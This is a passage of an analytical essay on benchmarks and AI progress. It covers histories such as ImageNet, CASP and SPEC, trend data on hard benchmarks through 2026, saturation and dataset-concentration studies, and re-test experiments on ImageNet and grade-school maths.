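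Every team had the same 1.2 million photographs, so more data cannot account for most of the lead. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported an error rate of about 18% for a single network trained only on the contest's data. Averaging five such networks lowered it to 16.4%, and adding two networks trained beforehand on a larger part of ImageNet brought it to 15.3%. The single network therefore accounts for roughly eight of the 11 points in the lead.

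That network still needed a lot of data and fast hardware. The team trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, which are chips designed for video games but also suited to the arithmetic of neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that memory and training time mainly limited the network's size, and they expected better results from faster processors and larger datasets.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that Yann LeCun and others had already applied to MNIST, an earlier benchmark of handwritten digits. On the MNIST leaderboard of February 1999, which Barocas and colleagues reproduce, a combination of such networks had the lowest error rate, 0.7%, and the best rival method, a support vector machine, had 0.8%. Yet most researchers did not switch to deep learning, and in the early 2000s methods related to support vector machines temporarily took the lead.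 AlexNet's test, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, was much harder than recognizing ten digits, and large networks could now make use of over a million photographs. A public benchmark was therefore not enough by itself, and the new data and processors probably made the difference.

The contest's own contribution was to persuade people. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until a striking result on a benchmark everyone understood changed minds. He thinks that without ImageNet and similar tests, acceptance might have taken many more years, or might not have come even by 2023. A delay seems plausible, but anyone with a product to improve had good reason to try a method that cut errors by two-fifths, and would presumably have noticed it eventually.

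The change was quick after 2012. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats 2013 as the first year of the new paradigm, the year LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, agree that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning, but also see a loss. As Eriksson and colleagues summarise their argument, benchmarks that reward accuracy alone favour methods that improve reliably with scale. Several other approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly around 2014. On this reading, the contest helped shape the kind of progress the field made, and researchers who cared more about explaining a model's decisions or saving energy were less likely to publish in prestigious venues.

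### Blind tests for protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Laboratories can work out the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but a difficult protein may take years. Biologists had therefore long wanted to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. They also needed a reliable way to test prediction methods, because a researcher who already knows a structure can adjust a method until it gives the right answer.

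CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has dealt with this problem since 1994 by testing predictions blind. Every two years, laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just determined or soon will. Prediction teams submit their predicted structures within days or weeks, before the laboratory results are public, so contamination in the usual sense is nearly impossible. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

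The main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages. A model with 40% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 70. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as roughly comparable with laboratory methods.

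In the decade before 2018, the best teams made little progress on the hardest proteins, those without a similar known structure to copy. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, from Google's DeepMind, reached a median score of nearly 60. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on these proteins and 92.4 across all the proteins in the contest. John Jumper and colleagues (2021) reported that AlphaFold 2's typical error was about 1 ångström for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. Jumper and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first for research driven by a benchmark.

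CASP fits the argument about fast feedback imperfectly, because a contest held every two years is far too slow for trial and error. DeepMind got quick feedback from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which laboratories had deposited well over 100,000 structures over half a century. The company could train on the older structures, test on newer ones as often as it liked, and enter CASP when it had something to show.

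By 2018, the archive and the databases of protein sequences, in which related proteins offer clues about which amino acids touch, had also grown. Deep learning had matured in vision and language, and DeepMind had access to Google's computers. CASP had been running for 24 years, so it doesn't explain the timing of the jump, but it did establish that the jump was real. DeepMind was a newcomer to structural biology with an extraordinary claim, and without a blind test, biologists might have spent years arguing over whether it had picked favorable examples.

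### Computer hardware

Computer buyers used benchmarks before AI researchers did. Hardy and colleagues trace them to measures of computer performance that helped customers choose among a growing range of machines. By 1976 benchmarks were fairly common in computing, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), and there were standard libraries of mock programs for testing machines. Manufacturers also advertised the number of instructions their machines executed per second, but this figure was little use for comparison when one machine's instruction did the work of several on another.

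In 1988 manufacturers founded two bodies to agree on fairer tests. One of them, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), measured processors with a set of real programs. For each program, it divided the running time on a reference machine by that on the machine under test. It then combined the ratios as a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios. Three programs that run 2, 2 and 16 times as fast as on the reference machine give a score of 4, whereas an ordinary average would give 6.7.

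The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) standardized tests of the databases behind banks and shops. Vendors had been quoting results on an informal test modelled on bank withdrawals and deposits, and some left out the parts of the test that slowed their systems down. The council wrote a full specification and made vendors publish each system's price along with its speed, so customers could compare the cost per transaction.

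Cliff Young, a Google engineer, writes in Computer Architecture Today that the launch of both benchmarks coincided with golden ages of rapid gains in processors and transaction processing. He admits that it is hard to tell correlation from causation here, but thinks good common metrics probably helped. He was also arguing for MLPerf, a similar benchmark for machine learning hardware that he was helping to develop.

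The timing of processor improvements gives only mixed support to the idea that benchmarks drive progress. In their standard textbook, John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that processor performance grew by about 25% a year until 1986 and about 52% a year from then until 2003. The faster growth began two years before SPEC existed, with simpler processor designs and smaller transistors. It slowed sharply after 2003 because chips were running too hot, although SPEC went on publishing benchmarks. SPEC may well have helped engineers choose between designs during the years of fast growth, but physics and chip manufacturing seem to have determined how fast performance improved.

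Vendors also learned to raise their scores in ways that did little for customers. One of the ten programs in SPEC's first set, matrix300, spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. Hennessy and Patterson recount that an IBM compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, learned to rearrange that line and made the program nine times as fast. If the other nine programs stayed the same, the overall score would rise by a quarter:

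9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25

A buyer with different programs might have seen no gain. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next set in 1992, but the practice continued. In 2024 SPEC invalidated more than 2,600 published results because an Intel compiler contained an optimisation aimed at one of SPEC's later test programs.

The TPC had a similar dispute in 1993, when the consultancy Standish Group accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database mainly to inflate benchmark results. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules. The council afterwards banned "benchmark specials", features that exist only for the test. In a foreword that Ruder quotes, Patterson writes that bad benchmarks force engineers to choose between changes that help users and changes that "only help with marketing".

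Hardware is the clearest of the four cases of one set of scores serving both engineers and salespeople. Gaming did not make the scores useless, because processors did become much faster and customers noticed. The two benchmark bodies survived partly because their members included rival manufacturers, who had good reason to expose each other's tricks.

### The missing comparison

None of these histories includes a similar field that had no benchmark. DARPA's speech programme of the 1970s comes closest. It had a numerical target but no common task, and its funding did not continue. Computers were so much slower then that the comparison is weak evidence.

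The histories offer some evidence that a benchmark is not sufficient for fast progress. MNIST did not start the deep learning revolution, progress on hard proteins was slow for a decade of CASP, and gains in processor performance slowed while SPEC was still in use. It is much harder to judge whether a benchmark was necessary, because showing that it wasn't would require a field that advanced as fast without one.

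Case histories are also a biased sample, because people tell stories like ImageNet's when something remarkable has happened. If 200 fields adopted benchmarks and one in twenty had a breakthrough in the following decade for unrelated reasons, there would be ten impressive case histories even if the benchmarks had contributed nothing. The histories seldom include disappointments, but Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss one, the Fragile Families Challenge. It gave researchers a shared dataset and a scoring rule for predicting events in young people's lives, and every model performed poorly. Some researchers wondered afterwards whether such events are predictable at all, although a small sample or missing information about the families could also explain the result.

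Most of these accounts also come from people whose methods won. Liberman wrote with Wayne, and Wilson works on deep learning. Researchers whose methods faded around 2014 might say the field stopped looking elsewhere, and nobody knows how far their methods would have come with a decade of comparable money and computing power.

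## Trend data on harder benchmarks and rising capability

AI models have improved quickly on tests designed to be difficult. On three of the benchmarks below, the best score rose from about 5% or less to more than 80% within two years. People who credit benchmarks with driving progress can point to this pattern, but it would also appear if models were improving for other reasons and researchers were writing harder tests to keep up.

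### Scores on five hard benchmarks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised the ARC-AGI benchmarks to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver studies a few coloured grids before and after a change, then makes the same change to a new grid. People can do this without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a yearly contest, at least two members of the public solved each task. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal.

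FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Humanity's Last Exam contains questions that specialists wrote on many academic subjects. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, is the oldest of the five.

| Benchmark | Best score near launch | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | low single digits (March 2025) | 24% (November 2025); 91% (December 2026) |
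| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | below 1% (March 2026) | 63% (September 2026); 81% (December 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% of 50 problems (July 2025) | 98% of 43 corrected problems (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | below 10% of 3,000 questions (January 2025) | 37.5% of 2,500 questions (November 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (November 2025) |

Both later ARC-AGI-2 scores come from contests with private tasks and strict limits on computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs them, put the first winner's cost at $0.20 per task. The second score comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news article about results the foundation released in December. A year earlier, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported 75% for the start-up Poetiq, which combined GPT-5.2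 with its own prompts and code. Poetiq used the public tasks and spent nearly $8 on each, so its result does not belong in the same series.

The ARC-AGI-3 row covers only the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Decoder reported that all leading models scored below 1% at launch, and its *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's score as 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. By December, according to Faisal, a newer Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Other harnesses can produce much higher scores, as in OpenAI's *How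 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Two of the other rows compare scores from different sets of questions. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in many problems, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50. The launch figure comes from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and OpenAI claims 98% for Astra on the corrected set. Humanity's Last Exam dropped about 500 questions in the months after its release. Google reported the 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without search or other tools.

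OpenAI reported the first SWE-bench Verified score, for GPT-4o, and Anthropic reported the second, for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because of faulty tests, so later scores are poor evidence of progress.

These scores also rise steeply because benchmark makers choose questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam tested each candidate question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. If a model can answer 700 of 1,000 questions on a subject, and a benchmark maker keeps only the other 300, the model scores 0% on the new benchmark. If its successor answers 800 of the 1,000, including 110 of the 300 hard ones, the benchmark score jumps from 0% to 37%, although the score on all 1,000 questions rises only from 70% to 80%.

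### Two broader measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index places models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. The method assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Researchers can then compare GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra, because models released between them link the old benchmarks to the new ones.

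Epoch AI's scale uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

The index smooths out the quirks of individual tests, but it covers only abilities for which someone has written a benchmark. It also needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks, because easy ones barely distinguish between strong models. With a slope of 0.1, a model 30 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 95%, and a model 40 points above it should score 98%.

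METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures how long a task a model can complete. METR gives tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and b determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours measure a person's working time, not the model's.

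METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards. In March METR corrected its method, lowering recent values by up to 20%. By May it had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this measure is also close to saturation.

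### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Famous benchmarks are unusual in how often researchers report new results on them. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded their results. Only about half had results from three or more dates, and 654, about one in six, had at least five record scores spread over a year or more.

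Some of these benchmarks used several metrics, so the team had 1,079 score histories to sort by shape. In 460 of them the best score grew steadily, in 378 it levelled off early, and in 241 it barely moved for a long time and then jumped. A score can level off because models have solved the test, methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Unlike case histories, though, the data include a count of the benchmarks that led to little progress. Publishing a benchmark is usually not enough to attract sustained work, let alone rapid progress.

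Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of them in regular use by AI companies. Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

saturation index = e^(−(gap/error)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the error. It was at least 0.7, which the team counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The formula does not account for how high the scores are, so all the leading models may be stuck at low scores on some of these benchmarks.

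The count also depends heavily on how the team calculated the error. To prevent a few enormous tests from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself. If the first model scores 82% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 78%, the standard formula gives an index of 0.08, which is low. The team's version treats the test as if it had about 22 questions and gives 0.89, which is high. When the team used the actual number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

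Older benchmarks and smaller ones tended to be more saturated. The effect of age was modest, and chance could explain the overall trend. Of the benchmarks from the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, because a test with more questions has a smaller error and so a lower index.

Many benchmark makers keep their questions private to make a test last longer. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they warn against relying on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks studied were private, so a single benchmark changes the private group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. Secrecy may still be worthwhile even if it does not delay saturation, because models that saturate a public test may have memorised the answers instead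 of learning the task.

Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, argued on its podcast in 2026 that a saturated benchmark is not a problem. Even if models solve a test on the day of its release, people learn that models can now do that kind of task. His main example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that he said lasted two years. His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable, because in 2020 he would have expected a system that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy far more than such systems did. Burnham replied that people had expected too much. The models can answer self-contained science questions, but GPQA did not measure how much that helps a working scientist.

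Burnham is right that a high score can remain good evidence of an ability, though Epoch AI makes benchmarks and so has an interest in their continued use. His reply gives less support to the claim that benchmarks drive progress, because if two versions of a model both score 98%, the test barely helps a researcher choose between them.

### Four explanations for the rising scores

The number of hard benchmarks has grown since 2023, and so have scores, training budgets and the number of AI researchers. The correlation between new benchmarks and better models could therefore have at least four explanations, which make different predictions about the timing of improvements and about performance on tasks that nobody has targeted.

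| Explanation | Timing | Tasks nobody targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks cause gains | Progress speeds up after a benchmark appears | Improve if the new methods carry over |
| Gains lead people to write harder benchmarks | Models improve first, and a new test follows | Were already improving |
| More computing power causes both | Many scores jump together when larger models arrive | Improve at a similar rate |
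| Developers train for the tests | Scores rise soon after a test becomes well known | Lag behind |

Researchers do write harder benchmarks in response to gains in capability. Adamczewski developed MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour without seeing the code. He meant it to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before he released it. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 now that contest entrants have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. This practice explains when new tests appear and why scores on them start low, but not why the models improved.

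METR's data provide a cleaner test of timing. METR first published time horizons in March 2025, but it also tested older models, back to GPT-2 from 2019. Time horizons had been rising for years before the measure existed, and the faster growth began in 2024, so METR's benchmark cannot have caused either trend. Other benchmarks might have, since developers were already using SWE-bench and similar coding tests.

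Scores on many tests have also jumped at about the same time, which suggests a common cause. Burnham pointed to the arrival of GPT-4, then reasoning models such as o1, and most recently coding agents that work reliably. Ott and colleagues found a slight cluster of large gains across language tasks in 2018 and 2019. More computing power is one possible cause, but reasoning models also depended on training with verifiable rewards, which requires automatic scoring.

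Results from the ARC contests are evidence that computing power is not the whole explanation for rising scores. During the 2024 contest, the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) describes it as surprising that progress was similar on a second leaderboard, where entrants could use the largest commercial models and 1,000 times the computing budget. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 36% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A year earlier, the winner on the private tasks scored 24%. Leading language models have thousands of times as many parameters as Faisal's model. On this benchmark at least, ideas about how to solve the puzzles substituted for a great deal of computing power.

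Benchmarks can attract people to work on those ideas. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. Entries rose from about 15,000 in 2025 to 98,000 in 2026, when there were two contests. This is good evidence that a benchmark can redirect effort, although ARC Prize has an interest in advertising it. It does not establish that AI as a whole advanced faster, because the start-ups would otherwise have worked on something else.

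The remaining possibility is that developers improve their scores on the tests and little else. The clearest warning comes from a test that ARC Prize ran with Duke University, described in The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same approach. In this case the solution was in the harness, not the model, but training on practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark could have a similar effect.

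If targeting were the main cause of high scores, the benchmarks that companies cite most should saturate fastest. Akhtar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a benchmark's saturation and the number of company reports that mention it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they drew most of their sample from benchmarks that already appeared in at least five reports, so nearly all of them were attractive targets. Private benchmarks saturate similarly, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because developers who can't memorise the secret questions can still train on thousands of similar ones.

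Scores rise after a benchmark becomes popular whether models are making useful progress or being trained for the test, so timing cannot separate the two. They differ in the results on tasks that nobody targeted, which ordinary trend data leave out. Burnham suggested keeping two very different tests secret, one of dull office work and one of new video games, and watching whether scores on both rise together. He acknowledged that a laboratory might happen to buy training tasks that resemble one of them.

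No single explanation fits all the evidence so far. The simultaneous jumps and METR's results for old models suggest that much of the general rise had causes broader than any one benchmark. The ARC contests suggest that a benchmark with prizes can greatly speed up work on its own kind of problem. Experiments are needed to determine how much of that work is useful elsewhere.

### Does competition on benchmarks narrow research?

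Benchmarks may concentrate researchers' effort on too few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues examined this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using data on more than 26,000 papers from Papers With Code. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when a field's papers use all its datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one.

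In the typical field the coefficient had reached 0.60 by 2020. A field with four datasets would have that value if researchers used them 12, 5, 2 and 1 times. After adjusting for the size and age of each field, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Across the whole collection, datasets from 12 institutions, mainly Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of all uses. This small group therefore strongly influenced what other researchers tried to improve.

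Researchers also borrow benchmarks from neighbouring problems. Only about 7% of papers on image generation tested their models on data collected for that purpose. Most work in face recognition relied on eight datasets, two of which their creators later withdrew, one after serious ethical violations. Police forces use face recognition, so gaps in those datasets, such as too few faces from some ethnic groups, can harm people outside the research.

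Koch and colleagues themselves give two reasons why some concentration may be healthy. A field needs many results on the same benchmark to learn whether the benchmark is any good, and few institutions could create the datasets that are expensive or depend on private records. The common task method requires some concentration, and the objection is about how much.

The trend was weaker in language research and reversed in some versions of the analysis. Half of the language fields borrowed datasets less than 27% of the time, compared with 72% in computer vision. The data also end in 2020, before companies began to build general models and test them on many subjects at once. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between 2022 and 2025. That range is broad, but a company may report dozens of scores while its engineers work to raise only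 a few.

Writing more benchmarks would not necessarily broaden research. In the typical field that Koch and colleagues studied, 62.5% of the datasets in use were made for that field, yet researchers used datasets from other fields 58% of the time. New datasets existed, but researchers had more to gain from a good result on a famous one. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend substantial funding for dataset work at less wealthy institutions and more professional credit for people who create datasets.

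## Experiments that re-test models on new questions

The most direct way to find out whether a score overstates a model's ability is to test the model again on newly written questions of the same kind. Researchers first did this thoroughly for image recognition, where they had broken a basic rule of statistics for years by reusing test sets. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, quotes a standard manual's advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets online and ran tens of thousands of evaluations on the popular ones.

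### Why a million models can share one test

Reusing a test set is harmless under one condition. Suppose researchers fix k models before anyone has seen the n test questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that at least one measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than ε:

chance of any such error ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

For a single model the chance is at most 2e^(−2ε²n), and the factor k comes from adding up the chances for all the models. On a test of 10,000 questions, one model's accuracy lies within 1.4 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. Covering a million models at once takes a margin of only 3.0 points, because the chance of a large error shrinks very quickly as the margin widens. With 500 questions, the same million models would need a margin of 13 points.

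### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

The bound fails as soon as researchers choose a model after seeing earlier scores, because the model then depends on the test questions.

In a hypothetical contest with 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers and sees each score. A typical sheet scores between 49.5% and 50.5%. She reverses all the answers on any sheet that scores below half, so every sheet is now slightly better than chance. For her final entry, she answers each question as most of the 1,000 sheets do. Each sheet holds a little information about the answers, and the vote combines it, so the final entry scores about 60%. On new questions it would score 50%. If she had fixed 1,000 entries before seeing any scores, every score would almost certainly have been within 2.3 points of the entry's true accuracy.

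The difference comes from how many possible entries the bound has to cover. Her final entry depends on 1,000 results, each above or below half, so it could have been any of 2^1000 entries. Putting 2^1000 in place of k widens the margin to about 19 points. In general, the possible error grows with √(log k/n) when the models are fixed and with √(k/n) when a contestant exploits the feedback this way.

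Researchers rarely submit random answers, but a team that keeps whichever settings raise its test score is doing something similar. Blum and Hardt tried an attack on the scoring method used by Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, and the leaderboard quickly became inaccurate as submissions accumulated. Most benchmarks have adopted neither of two proposed remedies. Blum and Hardt's Ladder announces a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so contestants can't learn from small random differences. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the other remedy, which lets analysts reach the test data only through software that uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one item.

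### New photographs for old benchmarks

On this theory, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should have become unreliable by the late 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new version of each test set. For CIFAR-10, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes such as frogs and trucks, they took 2,000 new pictures from the collection its creators had used. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the original period and paid online workers to confirm the labels, using instructions close to the original ones. They then ran existing models, some nearly a decade old, on the new pictures.

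Every model did worse. The table gives the percentage of pictures that four of them labelled correctly with a single guess.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| An early neural network on CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 77.5 |
| Best ImageNet model | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

When models had five guesses per photograph, the best model's accuracy fell on the new ImageNet test by the equivalent of about five years of progress. The drop is too large to be chance, because a test of 10,000 photographs measures accuracy to within about one percentage point.

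The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had drawn on the most feedback. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point improvement on the old photographs corresponded to about 11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the same improvement corresponded to about 17 points.

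This doesn't mean that later models were gaining extra ability. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct label is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two classifiers with skills of 2 and 1 would score 98% and 84% on pictures of difficulty 0, and 93% and 69% on pictures of difficulty 0.5. The weaker classifier loses more and the order stays the same, without any overfitting.

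The new photographs do seem to have been harder. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers picked each photograph as an example of its class, and made three versions of the new test. When they used the photographs that workers picked most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test. When they tried to match how often workers picked the original photographs, models scored about 12 points lower. All three versions had correct labels and came from the same pool, yet the choice of version changed scores by 14 points, as much as the range of scores among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet.

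In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a fault in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so by chance some difficult photographs looked easier than they were and were included in the new set. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. Tuning to the old test set might explain part of the remainder. Recht and colleagues had acknowledged that overfitting could have contributed about equally to every model's drop, which their comparison of old and new models would not detect.

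Other re-tests had similar results. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou recovered 50,000 digits that MNIST's creators had left out of its standard test set, and saw no overfitting when they tested models on them. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle contests. Contestants saw their public scores throughout, while the final ranking used questions scored only once. The paper finds little sign of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data.

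ImageNot tested network designs on a dataset with ImageNet's size and number of classes but as little else in common as possible. Moritz Hardt's group, which built the dataset, describes the study in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The group took pictures from a noisy web crawl, chose them only by how well the surrounding captions matched each class, and trained the best-known designs on them from scratch. The designs finished in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount. This result is more valuable for research than Recht and colleagues' re-test of finished models, because other teams copy designs and train them on their own data.

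### Why the test sets lasted

Part of the explanation is that the models were so alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. If two models each get 75% of photographs right and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of the photographs. The real pairs averaged 85%. The standard bound adds up the chances of error for each model, so it counts much of the same risk many times.

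By the standard method, about 257,000 models fixed in advance could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 public test photographs and all have measured accuracies within one percentage point of their true accuracies. Taking the models' similarity into account raised that number about fourfold. Similarity also stayed high when software automatically tried many settings or designs on CIFAR-10. But if a test set stays reliable because everyone submits variations on the same idea, it might become unreliable sooner in a field that explores more widely.

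Publishing habits may also help. *Datasets* points out that researchers usually publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous record, so the field behaves rather like the Ladder. But this limits only what researchers learn from one another. A company that runs a public benchmark on its own computers sees every score, including those it never publishes, and can use all of them to tune its models.

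### Hardt's case for rankings

Hardt concludes in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that benchmarks' main contribution to science is their rankings, not their scores. *Datasets*, which he co-wrote, goes further and says it is not scientifically meaningful to claim that "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%", because the number depends so heavily on which pictures someone happened to collect.

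If he is right, benchmarks are better suited to guiding research than to selling products. The accuracy a company advertises, such as 83%, is the part of the result that changed most when Recht and colleagues replaced the photographs. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, adds that test scores are especially misleading in comparisons between people and machines. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, people found the new CIFAR-10 pictures hardly any harder than the old ones, although models did worse on them.

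The thesis also affects benchmark design. Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, people building a benchmark only to rank models should collect one label per item and spend the rest of their budget on more items. Someone who needs an accurate score would want several labels per item.

Rankings replicate well when the models are far apart, but less well when the gaps are a fraction of a percentage point, as they mostly are in competition between AI companies. The ImageNet models in Recht's study scored from about 21% to 83%, and almost any sensible test would put most of them in the right order. The leader had 82.9% and the model in fourth place had 82.5%. On the new photographs both scored 72.2%, and the fourth-placed model came first while the old leader came third.

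Much of the evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Hardt and Recht both co-wrote the similarity study, and Hardt's group made ImageNot. This overlap is no reason to reject the results, and Recht's team released its data and code. But nearly all of the evidence concerns image classification, where everyone trained models on the same photographs.

### New school-maths questions

Outsiders usually can't tell what text a language model was trained on. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI therefore had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K on measures such as the number of steps and how often people found the right answer.

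Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2 points for tests of this size, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops. In several model families, models of nearly every size scored lower. The leading models of the time lost little, and even the models with large drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorisation, but that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops.

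The unevenness of the drops matters more for Hardt's thesis than their average size. On ImageNet, models with similar scores lost similar amounts, so their ranking stayed the same. If one language model scores 75% on GSM8K and loses 8 points on new problems, while another scores 70% and loses none, their order reverses on the new test.

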